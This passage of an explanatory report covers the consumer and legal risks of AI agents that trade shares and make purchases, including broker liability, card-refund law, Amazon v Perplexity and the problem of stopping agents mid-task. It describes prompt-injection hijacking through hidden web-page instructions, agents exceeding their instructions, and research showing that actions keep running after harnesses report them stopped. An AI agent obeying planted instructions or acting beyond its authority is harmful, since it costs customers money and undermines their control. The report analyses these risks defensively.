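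The separate account limits losses more reliably than an instruction to the model would. If an agent has $1,000 in its account and can only buy shares outright, it can lose at most $1,000. The customer also decides how much money the agent gets, whereas strangers added funds to Lobstar Wilde's wallet without its owner's consent. Borrowing would weaken the limit. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, pre-release terms for employees testing a later version of the product, allows agentic accounts to borrow on margin and warns that losses can exceed the initial investment.

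The separation applies only to trading. A connected agent can still see the balances, positions, order history and account numbers of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. Hidden instructions on a web page could not make the agent sell shares in the customer's main account, but they might get it to reveal what the customer owns.

### Which trades need approval

For outside agents, whether a trade needs the customer's approval depends largely on how the customer has set up the agent. An agent told to act without asking can trade without confirmation. At launch, Robinhood promised that agents would preview orders "when appropriate", but it lists simulating an order and placing one as separate tools. An agent that misinterpreted its instructions could therefore place an order without previewing it. Robinhood has begun adding its own approval step for outside agents, though not all customers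 have it yet, according to Finder. That step should be harder to bypass, because Robinhood's software can hold the order regardless of the model's output.

In September Robinhood announced Robinhood Agents, which customers set up in its app, choosing a model from a short list. Robinhood (2026) states that, by default, the customer must approve each trade. The customer can turn this requirement off at any time. Robinhood's older and stricter assistant, Cortex, fills in an order form but cannot trade until the customer taps the final button, according to Robinhood's *cortex agreement*.

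Requiring customers to approve trades in advance conflicts with some of what Robinhood is selling. A planned feature called Loops would let an agent look for opportunities "while you sleep", which is of limited use if the agent has to wait until morning for permission. Robinhood already offers trading in hundreds of stocks and funds around the clock from Sunday evening to Friday evening. If an agent trades at 3 a.m., a notification sent afterward cannot prevent the trade, and the customer may not see the notification for hours.

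Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that users can limit how much an agent trades at a time. Robinhood's disclosures make customers responsible for monitoring their agents but warn that AI-driven strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". Customers who take that warning seriously should set limits before the agent starts, because a limit still works when they are not monitoring it.

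### What disconnecting leaves in place

Disconnecting an agent stops it from sending new orders. Under the employee-testing terms, turning the agent off does not cancel or reverse orders that Robinhood has already received, and Robinhood has no obligation to cancel or reverse them. The terms for the public may differ, but customers would be unwise to assume that turning off an agent also cancels their open orders.

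Suppose an agent places an order to buy 100 shares at $20 or less, and the order stays open until it is filled or cancelled. The shares are trading at $22 when the customer disconnects the agent on Monday evening. On Thursday the price falls to $19.90 and the order goes through, even though the agent is no longer connected. To prevent this, the customer would have had to cancel the order separately.

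Brokers could give retail customers a full kill switch, like the one European rules require of trading firms. The switch should list open orders before cancelling them, because the customer may want to keep some, such as an instruction to sell if the price falls.

Shares that the agent has bought also stay in the account. Any data the AI company has already received remains on its systems under the company's own terms.

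### How much agents trade, and at which brokers

By late September 2026, more than 150,000 Robinhood customers had opened agentic accounts, and agents were using the company's tools almost 30 million times a day, or around 200 times per account. Many of these uses were probably price checks and other lookups. Roberts describes all 30 million as transactions, which overstates the amount of trading.

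The sums are still small. Customers held more than $250 million in these accounts, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of Robinhood's October earnings call. That was less than 0.1% of the platform's assets. Finder, a comparison site, gives a more recent count of about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion of trades. Together the figures suggest that the average balance was roughly $1,250 and that trades over about half a year added up to more than six times the money in the accounts.

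Agents could trade only shares at first. They can now also trade options and cryptocurrency, but they cannot combine options in a single order. They cannot yet trade event contracts, which pay out if a stated event happens, or futures.

Roberts lists eToro, Public and Coinbase as companies that let customers connect their own agents through MCP. Finder adds Webull, where agents can also trade futures and event contracts. It describes Public as keeping its AI inside its own app, though Public may offer both in-app AI and connections for customers' own agents.

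Finder also describes Composer, a tool at the broker SoFi that carries out a strategy the customer has reviewed in advance rather than leaving the decisions to an agent. This makes a disputed trade easier to resolve, because an employee can compare it with a rule such as "sell when the price falls below $40". With an agent, the two sides may have to argue about what the customer's instruction meant.

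### Is the broker responsible for the agent?

Robinhood states on its product page, *Put institutional power to work*, that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents, and that customers assume all risk for the orders their agents place.

On 23 June 2026, Representatives Bill Foster and Brad Sherman and other House Democrats questioned this position in a letter to SEC Chairman Paul Atkins (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). They asked whether a customer's decision to use an outside agent would "alter, limit, or absolve" the broker of its usual duties. They also asked whether the SEC had required order limits, approval procedures, logs or a process for disputes, and when an AI company would have to register as a broker or adviser. Finally, they asked whether Congress needs to pass new legislation.

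The members asked for answers by 31 July, but the SEC does not appear to have published a reply. The answer depends on which duty is at issue and whether the agent comes from outside the brokerage or runs in the broker's own app.

| Duty | When it applies | Outside agent | Agent in the broker's app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade checks | The broker sends an order to the market | Yes | Yes |
| Supervision | The broker's staff and business | Covers the connection, but probably not the agent's decisions | Covers more, because the broker runs the agent's tools |
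| Best interest | The broker recommends a trade to a retail customer | Usually not | Disputed |
| Adviser registration | A business gives investment advice for pay | Possibly, for the AI company | Possibly, for the AI company or the broker |

The Market Access Rule's pre-trade checks mainly protect the broker and the market, so an agent's order for $500 of the wrong shares will pass them. The duty to supervise covers the software the broker runs, such as the approval setting. That duty is hard to extend to the reasoning of a model that the customer chose and another company operates.

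#### When software makes a recommendation

The dispute matters most for Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule in force since 2020. A broker that recommends a trade to a retail customer must have good reason to believe the trade is in the customer's best interest, considering its risks and costs, and must not recommend an excessive number of trades. Agentic accounts are self-directed, meaning the customer makes the investment decisions. The rule does not apply if the broker recommends nothing.

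According to Roberts, Robinhood holds that hosting agents is not financial advice, and that acting on an agent's suggestion is like acting on one from the internet or a friend. This argument is fairly strong when applied to outside agents, because Robinhood does not choose the model and the conversation takes place in another company's app.

The argument is weaker for Robinhood Agents. Robinhood selects the available models, builds the tools, and supplies market data and the customer's portfolio. It also plans to charge for most of the models. In 2001 FINRA's predecessor told brokers that a website tool makes a recommendation if, for example, it takes in a customer's goals and finances and then displays specific securities to buy or sell. An agent that reads a customer's portfolio and proposes five stocks does much the same.

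Robinhood anticipates this objection in its employee-testing terms, which describe the output as coming from another company's model and the strategy as the customer's own. But a customer who asks "What should I buy?" has not supplied a strategy, and the answer, unlike most suggestions from a friend, comes through an app that the broker built. The SEC could reasonably treat that answer as the broker's recommendation, while treating an instruction such as "Buy $200 of Ford" as the customer's decision.

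Robinhood also has a financial interest in how often agents trade, because trading firms pay it for the right to execute its customers' orders. The Information points out that agents' orders might earn Robinhood less than people's orders if agents react to news faster, or more if their strategies are easy to predict. If the best-interest rule applied, Robinhood would have to manage this conflict of interest when its agent proposed a strategy that involved frequent trading.

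#### When software manages the account

American law generally requires a business that gives investment advice for pay to register as an investment adviser and act in its clients' interest. It makes exceptions for publishers of general advice and for brokers whose advice is only incidental to their brokerage. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot would argue that it isn't in the business of advising on securities.

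In 2019 the SEC said that a broker with continuing discretion over a customer's account is generally doing more than giving incidental advice. If an in-app agent traded without approval and its decisions counted as Robinhood's, the account would look like a managed one. Robinhood already sells managed portfolios through a separate company, which is registered as an adviser and has stricter duties.

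A disclaimer cannot settle this, because the Securities Exchange Act voids any contract term in which a customer gives up the protection of the Act or its rules. Robinhood's wording mainly helps the company argue that the duty never arose.

#### What the regulators have done

The House members urged the SEC to return to a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in the predictive software that brokers and advisers use. The SEC had withdrawn that proposal in June 2025, so the older rules have to cover agents for now.

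FINRA's 2026 oversight report named agents that act without human approval as a risk, according to Finder, but FINRA wrote the report for brokers and mainly discussed AI that they use themselves. CFTC staff similarly reminded firms in a December 2024 advisory that existing requirements apply when they use AI. These statements help when a broker's own agent makes a mistake, but they do not settle how much a broker owes a customer who brings an agent from elsewhere, the question Foster and Sherman put to the SEC.

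### A customer's options after an unwanted purchase

One of Robinhood's sample instructions is to buy $100 of a share "every time the price decreases 2% or more in 1 day". Suppose a customer with $5,000 in an agentic account gives an agent this instruction and turns approvals off, expecting at most one purchase a day. The agent sets up a task that checks the price every minute, the shortest interval in the employee-testing terms, and buys another $100 each time it finds the share down 2 per cent or more.

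One morning the share opens 2.5 per cent lower, at $50, and stays there. The task buys two shares a minute. After 50 minutes it has spent the whole $5,000, and the customer owns 100 shares instead of two. The customer is in a meeting and misses all 50 notifications, and by the time they look at their phone, the price has fallen to $47.

A $100 limit on each order would have allowed all of these purchases, but a $200 daily limit would have stopped the task after two minutes. Robinhood's pre-trade checks might have caught the repetition, since brokers must look for duplicate orders, but small purchases a minute apart can also be a normal strategy. The prices were ordinary, so the exchange would not cancel the trades.

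The customer should first pause the task and cancel any open orders. The table shows what each of the main remedies could achieve.

| Remedy | Possible result | What the customer needs to show |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel | Open orders do not trade | Nothing, but the order must still be open |
| Sell the extra shares | The loss stops growing | Nothing |
| Complain to the broker | An explanation, a correction or a payment | The instruction, the approval setting, the orders and the loss |
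| Arbitrate against the broker | A binding award | The same, plus a duty the broker broke and the loss this caused |
| Claim against the AI company | Compensation | The full conversation, and a fault for which its terms leave it liable |

Selling the 98 extra shares at $47 would leave the customer with a $294 loss. If the customer kept them, the loss would disappear if the price returned to $50 but double if it fell to $44. Waiting could also weaken a later claim, because Robinhood could argue that any further loss came from the customer's decision to hold the shares.

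#### Complaining to the broker

When Robinhood launched Agentic Trading, it said its support team could review exactly what a customer had asked the agent to do and compare it with what the agent did. That should be possible for the in-app agent, since the employee-testing terms provide for logging prompts, output and actions. It is less clear how this would work for an outside agent, because Robinhood would have the agent's requests to its tools and the resulting orders but may never have received the customer's instruction.

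A customer with an outside agent should therefore save the whole conversation, including any tool requests the AI app shows, before deleting anything. A screenshot of the approval setting is also useful. In this example, the instruction would show that "every time" was ambiguous, and the tool requests would show that the agent read it as "every minute".

A complaint about the trades is best sent in writing to Robinhood's support staff because, according to the employee-testing terms, the agent does not record complaints or pass them on. A complaint typed into the chat may therefore get a reply but no further action. FINRA requires brokers to keep written complaints for at least four years. Customers can also report the matter to FINRA or the SEC, which may investigate the broker but do not normally recover money for individual customers.

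#### Going to arbitration

The employee-testing terms send disputes to arbitration under Robinhood's ordinary customer agreement. FINRA runs the usual forum for disputes between brokers and customers. For claims of up to $50,000, a single arbitrator normally decides from documents unless the customer asks for a hearing. Courts overturn the arbitrator's decision only on narrow grounds.

The customer would have a good case if approvals had been on and Robinhood's software had let the orders through anyway. That would be a fault in the broker's system, like the fault that blocked Mizuho's cancellations in Tokyo, and the customer could prove it with records of the setting and the orders. The customer would also have a good case if a cancellation failed and they could show that Robinhood had received it in time.

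The customer's case is weaker when the agent misread an instruction and every system worked as designed, because the customer had turned approvals off and accepted that agents can misinterpret instructions. The customer could still argue that Robinhood built an in-app agent that allowed 50 purchases from one sentence without asking a question. If the customer used an outside agent, that argument would apply better to the AI company.

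The AI company is not a member of FINRA, so the customer cannot force it to join the same arbitration. AI companies' consumer terms usually limit their liability, often to a small sum or the fees the customer recently paid. The customer might need to bring two cases, with each company blaming the other, and few people would do that for $294.

Customers harmed by the same fault may do better by suing as a group. FINRA's rules do not allow class actions in arbitration, but they also stop brokers from using an arbitration clause to block one in court. If a Robinhood update switched off approvals for 20,000 people, a class action could be worthwhile even if each lost only a few hundred dollars. Claims that an agent misread instructions are harder to combine, because each customer wrote something different.

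Futures customers can also use the CFTC's reparations programme, which handles claims that registered firms or people broke the law on futures trading. A Webull customer, for example, could file a claim if an agent's futures trades went wrong. The customer has two years to file and must show that the firm committed a violation, not merely that the agent made a mistake.

#### Why investor-protection insurance does not pay

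Robinhood's securities businesses are members of the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), according to its disclosures. SIPC protects customers when a broker fails and their cash or securities are missing. It covers up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 in cash. It does not cover futures, cryptocurrency held through Robinhood, or a fall in the value of an investment. Some customers may mistake this protection for insurance against a rogue agent.

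In the example, Robinhood is still in business and nothing is missing from the account. If Robinhood failed that afternoon, SIPC would try to return all 100 shares, including the 98 the customer never wanted.

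## Mistaken purchases and payments by AI agents

Customers who connect an AI agent to a payment card have some advantages over those who connect one to a brokerage account. Shops often accept returns, and card companies have long had procedures for refunding disputed payments. But whether the customer gets the money back depends largely on what went wrong.

Suppose an agent spends $900 on a customer's card. There are at least three ways this could lead to a dispute:

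- Someone hijacked the agent. The customer asked for a laptop, but a web page contained hidden instructions, and the agent bought $900 of gift cards for a stranger.
- The agent exceeded its instructions. The customer asked for a refurbished laptop costing up to $600, and the agent bought a new one for $900.
- The customer regrets the purchase. They asked for a good laptop costing up to $900, the agent bought one, and they dislike the keyboard.

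### When an American bank has to refund the payment

In the United States, Regulation E covers debit card and other electronic payments from a consumer's bank account. It limits the consumer's loss when a payment is unauthorised, meaning that someone else made it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit.

eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits a customer's liability to $50 if they report a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss. The limit can rise to $500 after that, but only if the delay let the thief take more. If a thief took $900 in one payment and the customer called the bank a week later, the customer would still be liable for at most $50. If the thief took another $900 on the sixth day, and the bank could show that a prompt call would have prevented it, the customer would be liable for $500 of the $1,800.

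These limits do not protect a customer who gave someone else access to the account. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues the regulation, gives the example of a family member or co-worker who spends more than the customer allowed. The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* holds the customer "fully liable" until they tell the bank that this person may no longer make payments. If the same rule applies to AI agents, the customer who set a $600 limit must pay the whole $900.

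Lawyers disagree about whether it does. Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that AI agents could "dramatically increase bank liability". *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, the retail banks' trade body, treats the question as open. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) describes it as largely settled in the banks' favour, because a customer who hands over their credentials to a human or an AI is responsible for what follows.

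Goodwin's reading seems the strongest for an agent that exceeds its instructions. The exception applies to a "person" to whom the customer gave access, and the regulation defines a person as a human or an organisation. The bank would win even if the customer argued that a program is neither, because a payment is unauthorised only if a person other than the customer made it. If the agent is just a tool, either the customer made the payment or the company running the agent did, and the customer gave that company access.

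It is harder to decide whether a payment made by the hijacked agent was unauthorised. A payment is unauthorised if a thief used fraud to get the card or the account details, and CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* confirms that this includes login details obtained by tricking the customer. But whoever planted the instructions on the web page never obtained the card details. They manipulated an agent the customer had willingly connected, so a bank could argue that the agent exceeded its authority.

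A credit card gives the customer a better argument. Credit cards come under Regulation Z, which has the same exception for a family member who overspends, but its commentary in CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* also covers someone who "otherwise initiated the transaction" by fraud, without obtaining the card. That describes the hijacker fairly well. The customer's liability is again usually limited to $50, but the customer owes nothing if someone without authority orders online using only the card's number and printed details. A customer with a hijacked agent could therefore recover the full $900 on a credit card but might recover nothing on a debit card.

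The customer should both disconnect the agent and call the bank, whichever card they use. The exception for people the customer gave access to applies until the bank has notice, and switching off an agent in an AI company's app may not give the bank that notice.

### Disputes about the goods

Credit-card customers can also dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. CFPB's *Comment for 1026.13* lists examples including the wrong item, the wrong quantity and late delivery. The customer has 60 days from the statement to object and can withhold the disputed amount during the investigation, which the card company must finish within two complete billing cycles.

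The customer should win if the shop sent a different laptop from the one the agent ordered, but in the example the shop sent what the agent ordered. The customer could refuse the delivery, but the CFPB's example of a refusal involves goods that did not comply with the contract, and this laptop did comply. Customers who merely regret a purchase have an even weaker case, because the rule excludes complaints about the quality of goods they have accepted.

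Some customers who dislike the agent's choice will still claim that the shop failed to deliver as agreed. Goodwin warns of such "buyer's remorse dressed up as a Regulation Z dispute". If the card company accepts the claim, it usually takes the payment back from the shop through a chargeback. A shop with too many chargebacks risks penalties or losing its ability to take cards.

A customer whose agent exceeded its instructions has a more natural claim against the company that provides the agent. Goodwin says the payment statutes do not settle such claims, which therefore depend on what the customer said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. In its example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated condition but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The customer never mentioned connection times, but could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious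 condition.

The claim may also be small. The customer who wanted to spend $600 has a new laptop for their $900, so their loss might be $300, or the cost of returning it. Participants at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium doubted that many customers would pursue small claims against agent providers, whose terms usually require arbitration and restrict class actions.

### Refunds in Britain and the EU

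Under British and EU payment law, if a customer did not consent to a payment, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to £35 in Britain or €50 in the EU after a theft, or the whole loss if they were grossly negligent with their security details. The bank must prove that the customer authorised the payment, and a record that someone used the card may not be enough.

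Customers consent to payments in the form they have agreed with their bank. If the bank's terms treat an instruction from a connected agent as the customer's own, a mistaken $900 purchase is probably authorised. If the customer gave the agent their password against the bank's rules, the bank could call that gross negligence. But if the bank skipped the two-factor check that these laws generally require, the customer bears no loss unless they acted fraudulently.

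The bigger difference from American law is in the contract with the shop. British and EU consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, while the United States has no general equivalent. A customer in Paris could return the laptop because it cost too much or because they disliked the keyboard, without proving anything about the agent. The right does not cover goods made to order, flights or hotel bookings for fixed dates, and travel is one of the main things companies expect agents to buy.

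| Dispute over $900 | US debit card | US credit card | Britain and EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone hijacked the agent | Uncertain | Refund likely | Refund likely unless the customer was grossly negligent |
| The agent exceeded its instructions | Refund unlikely | Refund unlikely if the shop sent what the agent ordered | Bank refund uncertain; most goods returnable |
| The customer regrets the purchase | No refund from the bank | No refund from the card company | No refund from the bank; most goods returnable |

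In November 2025, the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation that would make payment companies refund customers tricked by a fraudster posing as their bank. This would help someone who approved a transfer after a fake call, but it is less clear whether it would help someone whose AI agent acted on a fake web page.

Britain has yet to decide how to adapt its rules. The Treasury's planned consultation on payments by AI agents had not begun by 30 June 2026, according to *Agents of change* by Sarah Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England. She listed consent to multiple transactions and liability for mistaken ones among the main unsolved problems. She thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to approve everything an agent does.

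### Is the contract with the shop binding?

A customer who cannot get a refund might try to undo the purchase. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every American state except New York has adopted, two programs can make a contract even if no human knew about it or reviewed its terms. The customer is generally bound by what their agent agrees to, just as Quoine's customers and B2C2 were bound by their programs' trades.

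Section 10 of the Act lets an individual undo an error they made while dealing with someone else's automated system if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must promptly report the error, take reasonable steps to return the goods and not have benefited from them.

Suppose a customer types "11" instead of "1" on a shop's website, and the shop charges them for 11 laptops without showing a confirmation page. Section 10 would let the customer cancel if they acted quickly. It would be less useful if the customer's own agent ordered 11, because the agent made the error and the shop's checkout page probably offered a chance to correct the number, even though only the agent read it. Section 10 would be more useful to someone who mistypes an instruction to the shop's own AI agent, if that agent buys immediately without asking for confirmation.

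The United Nations' trade-law body, UNCITRAL, adopted a different rule in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. The Model Law attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it, unless the parties agreed otherwise. But the other side cannot rely on an action the user could not reasonably have expected if that side knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

This rule covers an agent's mistakes as well as a human's, but it would not help the buyer of the $900 laptop, because the shop had no way of knowing about the $600 limit. It might help in the Consumer Bankers Association's example of an agent that buys 500 apples instead of five. A grocer who receives that order for a small flat, from someone who usually buys five, should suspect a mistake. The rule protects the customer only when the seller could notice the error, and Mance proposed roughly the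 same test in *Quoine*. Because the rule is part of a model law, it has no force until a country enacts it.

### How a signed mandate records consent

Many of these disputes depend on what the customer told the agent, which the shop and the bank usually don't know. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is a shared format for giving them proof. It uses digitally signed records called mandates, which work differently depending on whether the customer is present:

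1. If the customer is present, the agent finds a laptop and the shop supplies a final basket with the price. The customer checks the basket and signs it, creating a Cart Mandate.
2. If the customer will be away, they sign an Intent Mandate in advance. It might allow one refurbished laptop for up to $600, bought by Friday. The agent can complete the purchase without asking again if it finds one that meets those conditions.

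The signature lets others check that nobody has changed the mandate since the customer signed it. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* explains that this counters hidden instructions meant to alter an order on its way to the shop. If a hijacked agent tried to buy gift cards with a mandate for a laptop, a payment company that compared the purchase with the mandate could refuse the payment. But a thief could set up a fake shop and get the agent to buy a worthless laptop for $599, which would satisfy every condition in the mandate.

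When an agent exceeds its instructions, the mandate is strong evidence. If the mandate sets a limit of $600 and the receipt shows $900, nobody has to reconstruct a conversation or rely on the agent's account of it to show that the agent overspent.

However, under the American rules, proving that the agent exceeded its authority does not by itself entitle the customer to a refund from the bank. The customer is in the same position as the person whose relative overspent. The proof is more useful against the agent's provider, which either ignored the limit or failed to enforce it. If the bank received the mandate with the payment, the customer could also argue that the bank had notice that any payment above $600 was unauthorised. That argument is untested, but it would give banks a good reason to check mandates before paying.

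A mandate does not help a customer who regrets a purchase. If the customer signed for a laptop costing up to $900 and got one, the mandate mainly helps the shop defeat a false claim that the agent acted without permission. A mandate also cannot correct a limit that was wrong from the start. If the agent drafts the mandate with a limit of $900 when the customer said $600, and the customer signs without reading it, the evidence will favour the agent's provider.

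### What the card networks promise

Card networks can protect cardholders more than the law requires. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, Visa, Mastercard and the other major networks already promise that cardholders will pay nothing for unauthorised transactions, and they offer extra chargeback rights. The promise should help when someone hijacks an agent, but whether it applies still depends on what counts as unauthorised.

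Visa and Mastercard have recently issued rules or guidance on purchases by agents. Goodwin reports that Visa requires companies offering such purchases to register with Visa, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match the instruction and keep detailed records. A company that follows the rules will probably avoid fines from the network, but a customer can still claim that its agent exceeded their instructions. Goodwin does not describe any new right to a refund in that case. *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, by the payment processor Worldpay, describes liability as largely unresolved once a dispute goes beyond straightforward fraud.

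Evotek's *Who Is Liable When AI Goes Shopping* reports that American Express has gone further by promising to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents. The value of that promise depends on the definition of "erroneous". If it covers the $900 laptop bought against a $600 limit, it fills the largest gap in the American rules. If it also covered a laptop the customer merely disliked, some people would use it to return things for free.

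Agents may also pay in ways that bypass the card networks, such as with stablecoins. Shops could save on card fees and offer a discount for such payments, which an agent told to find the lowest price might take. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that the customer could then lose the networks' protections and perhaps legal protections too. A customer can avoid this by giving the agent only a credit card to pay with.

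New US rules on AI agents seem unlikely soon. Chargeflow (2026), which sells software for handling card disputes, found no Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule or guidance on AI agents as of November. It also reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said in September that it was not the time for new laws on AI agents, though he warned companies against using them to avoid blame.

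### Robinhood's card for agents

Along with Agentic Trading, Robinhood launched a credit card for AI agents with controls that can block a bad purchase. The agent gets its own virtual card number and, by default, cannot see the customer's main card number or other Robinhood accounts. The customer sets a spending limit that the agent cannot change, can add a monthly limit, and can delete the card at any time.

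A $600 limit on this card would have blocked the $900 laptop no matter how badly the agent misread its instructions. It would also have blocked the $900 of gift cards, although a hijacker could still have bought $600 worth. But a customer who uses the agent for groceries, travel and electronics might need a monthly limit of $2,000, which would allow all three purchases. Setting a new limit for each large purchase would be safer but somewhat less convenient.

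Customers can also choose to approve every purchase before it goes through. This is the only one of the card's controls that helps them avoid purchases they would regret, because they can check the laptop before paying. The approval request would need to show the model, price and return policy, since a customer who saw only "Pay $900 to an electronics shop?" would not know that the laptop had the wrong keyboard. Goodwin suggests requiring confirmation only for riskier purchases, such as those from unusual shops or for unusual amounts.

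Deleting the card may also help the customer in a later dispute. The customer deletes it through the company that runs the card programme, so the card issuer would find it hard to deny knowing that the agent had lost its authority.

### Amazon v Perplexity: can a shop refuse an agent?

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the shop, rather than a customer, objected to agents' purchases and wanted to stop them altogether. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. The user's own browser then communicates with Amazon.

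Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them. Amazon sued in November 2025, mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that threatened its advertising and upselling income, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

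On 9 March 2026 a district judge sided with Amazon. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had entered Amazon's systems without permission, and ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out and destroy the data they had collected. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the order before it took effect. The Ninth Circuit set the order aside on 4 August.

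The appeals court reasoned that the hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission, and that "whoever" means a person. It treated the assistant as a tool, "however advanced". Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, so it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

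The ruling is narrow. It concerned only hacking law, and the court expressly left shops free to enforce their terms of use. Courts might also treat an agent differently if it runs on its developer's servers and contacts the shop from there. But if other courts treat agents as their users' tools when the agents make payments, customers will find it harder to claim that an agent's purchase was unauthorised.

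Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners were "best positioned" to guard against agents' rogue actions (MLex, 2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, relying on contract law and accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The district court does not appear to have ruled on it yet.

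Amazon has also used technical barriers. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users saw a message saying an unauthorised agent violated conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent could not see passwords or payment methods.

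Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is reasonable, because a shop that knows it is dealing with an agent can ask for a mandate, query an order for 500 apples and keep better evidence for a dispute. But identification also lets a shop exclude every agent except its own, including one that would have found the customer a cheaper laptop elsewhere. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves, and shops to give a security or fraud reason for blocking one, would deal with both problems. For now, a customer whose agent Amazon blocks can only shop there themselves or go to another shop.

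## Stopping an AI agent partway through a task

The person or firm running an agent may have to stop it partway through a task. Stopping the language model prevents new decisions, but the earlier ones stay in force. A shop that blocks an agent, by contrast, does so before the agent has bought anything.

### What keeps running after a stop

Suppose an investment firm tells an agent to buy $1 million of European bank shares and to sell share-index futures as a hedge. By mid-morning the agent has bought the shares and left an order with the broker to buy another $200,000 worth if the price falls 2 per cent. It has also started a second agent to follow the news and scheduled a program to check the position every hour. An employee then presses stop before the agent has placed the hedge.

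Stopping an AI agent's model prevents further output, but it does not cancel an order already open with a broker, take back login details that a second agent has borrowed, or stop a program scheduled to run every hour. That program may even start the model again.

Sub-agents can be as powerful as the agent that started them. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested coding agents and found that, in all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write files outside its assigned folder whenever its parent could. Google's Gemini CLI could list its background processes but had no tool for stopping them.

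Work already under way may also finish after the screen shows that it has stopped. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a test in which researchers interrupted a 30-second command. The harness, the conventional software that carries out the model's requests, immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to the end and took full effect in all three runs.

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found similar faults in six widely used toolkits for building agents. In all six, an action could take effect after the toolkit had reported the run as cancelled. Khan's test programs did not use a language model, so the faults came from the toolkits themselves.

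Five of the toolkits can hold an action until a person approves it, but they still run other actions in the same step. Suppose an agent asks for approval to pay a supplier $50,000 and, in the same step, tries to email the supplier that the money is on its way. The toolkit holds the payment but sends the email. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on one toolkit, LangGraph. All 577 actions in the same step as an approval request took effect during the wait, while none of the 694 actions in later steps did.

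How often this happens depends on the model and the task. On tasks that Khan wrote to make the fault possible, GPT-4o combined an action needing approval with another tool call in 14 per cent of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4 per cent. On more natural customer-service tasks, models made their changes one at a time, so they did not expose the fault.

### Choosing a safe state

The EU AI Act does not define a safe state for a half-finished trade. Perez points out that suddenly shutting down a chemical plant can itself release dangerous material, so trained operators shut it down in a set order. The investment firm also has to choose its next steps carefully, because the half-finished trade has left it with $1 million of unhedged shares.

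The table shows what would happen if the shares and the index then both fell or both rose by 3 per cent. It assumes that the firm acts immediately after the stop, that selling the shares costs 0.2 per cent, and that placing the hedge costs $200. In the last two rows, the firm also cancels the open order.

| Response | If prices fall 3 per cent | If prices rise 3 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the agent and change nothing else | Lose about $32,000 | Gain $30,000 |
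| Cancel the open order | Lose $30,000 | Gain $30,000 |
| Complete the hedge | Lose $200 | Lose $200 |
| Sell the shares | Lose $2,000 | Lose $2,000 |

Freezing a trading agent is a bad response to a fall in price, because any buy orders it has left open can still buy more shares on the way down. A stop should cancel orders that would increase the position and normally keep those that would reduce it.

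Completing the hedge costs least if the agent's plan was sound. If the employee stopped the agent because it was about to buy futures instead of selling them, finishing its plan would double the loss to about $60,000. Conventional software should therefore place the hedge, following instructions that a person approved before the agent started. Even a correct hedge protects only against a fall in the whole market. If the bank shares fell 3 per cent and the index didn't move, the firm would still lose $30,000.

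Selling the shares is better if the agent has bought the wrong ones or been hijacked. But the 0.2 per cent cost assumes a calm market. Selling $1 million of a thinly traded share in a hurry could cost the firm as much as the price fall it was trying to avoid.

A reasonable default for this firm would be to cancel the orders that add risk, place the prearranged hedge and have a person decide soon afterwards whether to sell. A retail customer who has bought $500 of shares with their own money usually only needs any orders that add risk to be cancelled.

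The firm can also make stopping safer by having the agent trade in smaller steps. If the agent buys $100,000 of shares, hedges them and repeats this ten times, a stop would leave at most $100,000 unhedged. A 3 per cent fall would then cost about $3,000, though trading costs would be slightly higher.

### Why the agent should not control its own stop

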